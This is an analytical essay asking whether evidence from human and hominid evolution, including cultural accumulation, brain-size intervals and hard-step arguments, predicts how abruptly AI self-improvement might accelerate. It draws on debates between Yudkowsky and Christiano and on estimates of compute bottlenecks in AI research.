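Another argument about culture doesn't depend on whether culture changed anyone's genes. People can do far more than chimpanzees, and much of that difference may come from thousands of generations of shared knowledge rather than from a better brain.

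In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues against the idea that AI systems will suddenly gain abilities much faster than their training can account for, as humans supposedly did. He notes that in most species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on some of what they had learned, each generation could build on what the last one knew.

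Pope estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person per generation, compared with one for evolution. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn is kept in the culture, that is about 120,000 updates for each one that evolution makes.

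The estimate assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a whole generation of selection, although selection acts on many genes across a whole population at once. The estimated speed of culture relative to evolution is also proportional to the share of learning that survives, which nobody has measured. If one part in 12 million survived, culture would be about 100 times as fast as evolution, and at one part in 1.2 billion it would be no faster. Pope is conservative in another way, since he counts only one person's learning. The number is best read as an illustration. His qualitative point that culture is faster than evolution is much safer, because people went from stone tools to computers in a few thousand years with almost no change in their brains.

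Pope thinks individual ability rose smoothly as brains improved, and that the sudden gains came from culture. If this is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence about the returns to brain design. If a modest improvement in the brain was just enough for knowledge to start accumulating, the eventual results would be enormous, but a second improvement of the same size would not produce a similar leap, because knowledge would already be accumulating.

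This weakens any argument for high returns based on what humanity has achieved. It weakens the fossil evidence less, because that evidence concerns how long hominid brains took to enlarge and how much tissue they needed. But the fossil evidence covers only a threefold increase in brain size, which is far less impressive than the difference between a chimpanzee's tools and a Moon landing.

### One-time gains

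In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky discusses how hard it is to tell how much of human success came from better brains, since humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. He compares this to working out which investments did well when you know only the return on the whole portfolio. The more of human success we attribute to population size or writing, the less we can attribute to better brains.

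Chimpanzees couldn't have used culture the way we do. Even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Shared knowledge and individual intelligence were both necessary, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

Yudkowsky accepts that this doesn't settle the matter. Speech and writing let thought accumulate across people and centuries, and a species can begin doing that only once. If most of the human advantage came from that one-time change, we would have no reason to expect a similar leap from a machine with a better brain than ours.

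He answers that humans may be barely past the threshold, "more like 1% over" it than 99%. People share knowledge slowly and badly because they can't copy a skill from one head into another, and every student has to learn mathematics from the beginning. A group of AI systems could copy whole skills, or make thousands of duplicates of its best thinker.

He then raises an objection to his own answer: the first 1% might be worth more than all the rest. A thousand people who share a little might outperform a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly might still do worse than a hundred million who share a little. Yudkowsky doubts that most of the benefit comes at the start, and asks why the printing press would then seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing.

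The formula for the stock of knowledge supports Yudkowsky's view. Raising the share each generation keeps from 0% to 1% increases the stock by only about 1%, but raising it from 1% to 99% multiplies the stock by 99. The result could differ if the most useful discoveries are also the easiest to preserve, or if extra knowledge soon stops being useful. Still, there is no general reason to think the first step towards sharing knowledge brings most of the benefit.

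Yudkowsky also considers a threshold of generality, as in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, where any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. He finds this much less plausible, since some people never manage to understand linear algebra. They could in principle simulate a great mathematician's brain with pencil and paper, but they still wouldn't understand the subject themselves.

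He concludes that hominids probably crossed some important thresholds, but that it would be strange for such a young species to have crossed all of them. Every invention is in some sense a one-time gain, and inventions have kept coming. He admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim that the big gains are over.

This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of further large gains, but it doesn't restore the human–chimpanzee gap as evidence about brain design. If machines gain a great deal by sharing knowledge perfectly, those gains would come from better sharing, and they could occur even if each improvement to the underlying mind were much harder to find than the last.

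### When a reinvestment loop began

Tyler counted culture as self-improvement because people learn from their culture and extend their abilities with machines, rather than thinking with their brains alone. His clearest example was the computer industry, which uses each generation of computers to design the next. Yudkowsky replied that inventing science is not the same as rewriting the brain's circuitry. He agreed that knowledge had been helping to produce more knowledge, with a multiplication factor above one, but said this had happened while brains stayed roughly constant.

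They were describing different loops. If a reinvestment loop can consist of knowledge that helps people gain more knowledge, then Tyler was right that one began long ago. That loop has no sharp starting date. Hominids were making stone tools by 2.6 million years ago, but for most of the time since then the tools changed so slowly that little knowledge seems to have accumulated. The number of steps needed to make them began to rise about 600,000 years ago, which is a plausible date for the loop's start. Engraved ochre about 77,000 years old from Blombos Cave in South Africa suggests that people were recording information in symbols by then. Writing, printing and organised science each made it easier to keep knowledge and build on it.

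The case for a feedback loop is weaker if the loop has to improve brains as well as knowledge. Culture may have strengthened selection for good learners for as long as there was something to learn, and population growth may have added mutations. Both would have raised the feedback strength above zero. But hominids still could not use what they knew to design a better brain. Pope, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, agrees that humans have never been able to change their own brain architecture. People discovered how genes store information only in the twentieth century, long after human brains had stopped evolving to be larger.

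## Whether returns measured on evolution carry over to machine design

The returns to machine design could be quite different from the returns to natural selection, because people who design machines use different methods and have different goals. This would be true even if hominid minds had little influence on their own evolution, so that the fossils showed roughly how much ability natural selection got for each unit of design effort. The record may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it was, because only a species that became intelligent can study how it happened.

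### How hard each step is for engineers

Yudkowsky considers whether human intelligence was easy for natural selection to create but will be hard for engineers. He thinks people overrate natural selection, and one of his examples is the wheel. A freely rotating wheel is very efficient, but wheels have evolved only a handful of times. One turns inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel. A larger wheel would have to grow from living tissue and evolve through intermediate forms that were each useful, and selection almost never finds such a series. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and solve its problems before building anything.

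Yudkowsky concludes that foresight should let engineers get past many obstacles that stop natural selection, and that selection should rarely get past obstacles that stop engineers. If so, no step towards intelligence should take engineers more design effort than it took natural selection. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. He mentions that engineers have not yet built a machine that fully reproduces itself, which living things did very early. Natural selection also tests each variant on whole animals over whole lives, and that much testing is hard to imitate.

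Yudkowsky applies the rule to an imagined forecast in which engineers take eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. He says he would be astonished if the second step took that long, because natural selection took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to us. If eighty years of engineering matched 600 million years of brain evolution, the last 1.7 million years would correspond to about twelve weeks. Ninety years would be in proportion only if selection on brains had been about 400 times as strong after *Homo erectus* as before.

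But the rule only sets a maximum, as Yudkowsky admits. Ninety years is far less than 1.7 million, so the forecast is consistent with the rule. The early steps might be vastly easier for engineers than they were for selection, and the last step only somewhat easier. The difficulty would then rise sharply for engineers at a point where it did not for evolution, even though every step was easier for them.

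Yudkowsky thinks this is possible but unlikely, because nothing we have observed suggests that the two curves differ in that way. Humans and chimpanzees also share nearly all their brain structures, so anyone who could build the brain of *Homo erectus* would already have built most of a human one. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake. If the two steps turned out to have taken equally long, he would guess that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, much as chess programs beat people without thinking like them.

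AI has developed more like the chess programs. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how abruptly AI would advance. Paul Christiano is an AI researcher who pioneered training AI with human feedback. In the debate, Yudkowsky described GPT-3, a language model, and MuZero, a game-playing program, as less deeply general than a chimpanzee but better than one at producing text or playing Atari games. Engineers did not build a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a *Homo erectus*, so the intervals between these stages in evolution have no obvious counterparts in AI. The icing argument works for a machine built like a brain but gives little guidance about other machines.

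### When selection changes its target

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, Christiano objects to the evolutionary evidence on the grounds that natural selection was not selecting for the abilities that make humans so powerful. A chimpanzee's success in raising offspring depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or building on what earlier generations knew. Selection could therefore leave chimpanzees bad at these things even if simple changes to their brains would have made them much better. Once our ancestors' way of life began to reward such skills, they could improve very quickly.

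Christiano argues that natural selection couldn't have favored the abilities behind human dominance earlier for their eventual usefulness, because it doesn't respond to the needs of an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, although their group may gain enormously. On this account, human dominance was close to a side effect. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more smoothly, without a long chimpanzee-like stage in which AI is nearly useless.

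An engineering team that has only ever tuned an engine for power can probably cut its fuel consumption a good deal in the first month of trying, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. That early success doesn't mean later months will go as well. If human abilities rose suddenly for a similar reason, the gap between humans and chimpanzees reflects easy improvements that selection had not yet made, and we can't conclude that returns stayed high as those improvements ran out.

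Christiano's argument is a weaker objection to the evidence from brain size, because the interval test compares stages within the roughly three million years over which brains grew. The argument still matters if selection for general intelligence became much stronger partway through that period.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky replied that even a side effect is evidence about how minds can be built. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so it cannot have added very many since our line split from the chimpanzees'. Yet selection for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other people produced brains that could go on to build nuclear power stations. A fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must therefore be able to open up many fields at once, whatever selection originally favoured it for. AI developers might come across a similar change.

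Yudkowsky also thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away the main counterexample. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. No chimpanzee can drive a car, even with ten times as many accidents as a person. Yudkowsky said Christiano had given a reason why AI might be different but had not worked out what curve to expect instead.

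Yudkowsky conceded that aiming for general ability should change the curve at least somewhat. He also found it very plausible that AI systems would first become general while still weaker than humans. His reply shows that small changes in design can have large effects, but not how often they do. If the decisive change was the one that let knowledge accumulate across generations, that change could have had such an enormous effect only once.

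In the same exchange, Christiano expected AI to overtake people as the main source of AI progress at about the time it became as fast as they were. He said cultural evolution must likewise have overtaken genetic evolution when it became as fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history that had happened. If both rates changed gradually, there must have been such a moment, but nobody can date it, and it may have passed quickly. Yudkowsky pointed out that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards.

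*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the essay gives this a very rough probability of 50%. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems, and the essay gives this 30%. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%.

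Culture may have been useless to chimpanzees, or too complicated for them, without better memories or social skills. Small gains in copying accuracy matter a lot once copying is good, so culture could become valuable quite suddenly as other abilities improved. In that case, there was no earlier advantage for selection to act on. AI could go through a similar jump even if its developers were aiming for usefulness all along.

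The second claim is open to doubt because developers overlook things too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on their limitations. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to a training process they don't understand well. They may have to train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that more useful abilities follow, which is close to how selection produced human intelligence. Still, Christiano doesn't need a claim this strict. Progress could remain fairly smooth even if developers missed some simple changes, as long as no single one mattered very much.

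Progress toward powerful AI since the debate has so far looked more like Christiano's picture of the early stages. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a gradual automation of AI research. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a powerful prototype whose predecessors had been of little use in that research. AI has gradually taken on more of the research. But both expected very rapid progress later, and they disagreed mostly about how much warning there would be.

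### Hard steps and planets without observers

Intelligence might be extremely difficult to evolve even though it evolved here. Only planets where it evolved have anyone to study its evolution, which creates a bias called an observation selection effect. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed the consequences of this effect in 2012. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and some approaches require no correction. According to Yudkowsky, the approaches that do require one lead to a variant of a conclusion Robin Hanson had reached in 1998.

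Yudkowsky gives the example of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks in order. Each lock takes much longer than that on average, perhaps ten hours or a hundred. If all five are ten-hour locks and opening them depends purely on luck, only about one lockpicker in 6,000 finishes in time. Those who finish spend an average of about 50 minutes on each lock and have about 50 minutes left over. This remains roughly true if one of the locks is a hundred-hour lock, although far fewer people succeed.

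A hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment within a short period. Suppose lock A takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open and lock B anywhere from 0 to 20, with every time in the range equally likely. Among people who open both in a total of two hours, A is just as likely to take an hour and a half and B half an hour as the other way round. A's greater difficulty reduces the number of people who succeed, but it does not affect their times.

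If the evolution of intelligence required several very unlikely steps, we should therefore expect to find them spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history, however much they differed in difficulty. With n hard steps in a habitable period of length T, the chance that a particular one took less than time x is

1 − (1 − x/T)^n.

Suppose there were five hard steps and the Earth is habitable for five billion years. The steps would be about 830 million years apart on average. A particular step would have a 0.4% chance of taking less than four million years, roughly the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, and about a 5% chance of taking less than fifty million years, Yudkowsky's figure for the time from mouse-like ancestors to humans. He therefore thinks a hard step is implausible in the hominid interval and improbable, though not quite impossible, in the longer one. The origin of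 life and the first multicellular organisms are better candidates.

Phil Goetz had raised a related doubt in the 2008 debate. He wrote that the rapid evolution from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans supports Yudkowsky's case only if evolution reliably produces increasingly intelligent creatures. He suggested that conditions may have happened to favour intelligence for a while, and that we see a rapid rise because we are its result. Another commenter answered that such an effect should by default speed up the whole history that led to us, not just its last stretch.

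That answer assumes that the only deadline was the end of the Earth's habitable period, but Goetz's suggestion could imply a much earlier one. If conditions favoured large brains for only a few million years, only species that completed the steps within that time would have become intelligent. This would undermine the interval test, because the steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from there to *Homo sapiens* could then have taken similar times even if the second was far harder, just as the locks do.

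However, the lockpicker model suits steps that depend on a single stroke of luck, and brain growth doesn't seem to be such a step. Brain size depends on many genes with small effects, and over hundreds of small changes good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so a species is very unlikely to get through them all ten times faster than expected. A single rare innovation, perhaps in the capacity for grammar, could fit the model better, but we could learn little about it from skulls.

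A step that was truly hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers. Complex cells and multicellular life may each have taken about a billion years to evolve, but people have had no comparable difficulty making complicated things out of complicated parts. Yudkowsky drew one warning from the theory of hard steps, but with little confidence. If many different self-improving programs all stalled at the same point below the intelligence of a mouse, that point might be a hard step, and the first program to get past it might then improve much further. No such barrier has kept AI systems from contributing to AI research, although they may still lack some ability that mice have.

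### Measuring feedback in AI research

Researchers cannot measure the strength of feedback from fossils, but they can study it directly as AI plays a growing role in AI research. AI systems have already found better ways to train neural networks and multiply matrices, and they run experiments to improve other AI systems. Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found improvements that cut language model training time by 1%.

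In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task takes, or how good the results are for a fixed investment. He expected AI to eventually make the whole field twice as productive. Its speed might then double again in six months, and once more in another three. Doubling times can only keep shrinking like this if feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of the work.

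In the economists' growth model described earlier, this means λ, the returns to extra research labour, must exceed β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Ord explains that the extra labour can come from better software even if the supply of computers is fixed, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run.

Research requires computers to run experiments and people or AI systems to devise them. Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is above 1, researchers can compensate for the shortage by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually stops extra researchers from helping.

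Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by greatly increasing the computing power per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. They tried two models. In one, research depends on the total amount of computing power. In the other, it depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and each experiment costs more as those models grow.

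The table shows how far apart the results are. The middle row is an illustration that assumes labour and computing have equal weight and start at equal levels.

| | Total computing power matters | Number of near-frontier experiments matters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Research effort after a thousandfold increase in labour | About 330 times as much | No increase |
| Condition for runaway growth from software alone | λ > β | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

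The estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments, and runaway growth would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, partly because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. In the first model, they think an explosion from software alone is at least possible. Earlier research on whether λ exceeds β gives mixed answers.

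Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true share changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so, because assuming a constant share in effect holds the number of experiments constant. Some of the wage data came from job advertisements and salary websites. The first model uses the better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed the result completely.

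The second model would make AI research similar to hominid evolution. Better AI systems would supply more labour, but the number of experiments would determine the total research effort, so feedback strength would be close to zero. More chips could still raise the effort, and better AI might help to produce them, but that loop depends on factories and takes longer.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, distinguishes an AI system from its "improver", meaning whatever proposes, tests and selects changes to it. A system can keep improving while its improver stays the same, so rapid improvement alone does not show that feedback is strong. Yudkowsky describes hominid evolution this way, with natural selection as the improver. To detect a reinvestment loop, researchers would have to test the improver itself, for example by giving successive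 AI systems the same starting model, time and computing power and comparing how much each can improve that model.

The time each cycle of the loop takes also matters. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for improving the way companies train models, to decades for replacing the machines that print chips. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon. He finds it quite plausible that growth will speed up while AI shortens the loop, become a steady but much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

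Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their loops take. He also warns that AI research could become dangerous without runaway growth. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Better minds and more minds

The hominid record has one advantage over these studies because it concerns the quality of minds. In models of software efficiency, progress means more AI researchers, each no cleverer than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that economists have yet to model an actual intelligence explosion. Hominid evolution produced cleverer individuals, so the conditional limit that the fossils set on any fall in returns is evidence about gains in individual intelligence, which the efficiency estimates leave out.

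The hominid record is weak evidence about machines, because it comes from a different design process working on a different kind of mind, and it stops at human intelligence, where Good's explosion would begin. Measurements of how fast AI researchers find better algorithms come from the process people are trying to forecast, so they deserve more weight where the two conflict. The fossils contain no evidence about feedback to weigh against those measurements. Whether a thousand times as many AI researchers would speed up progress 330-fold or not at all depends on how much they can learn without running more large experiments, a constraint that natural selection never faced.
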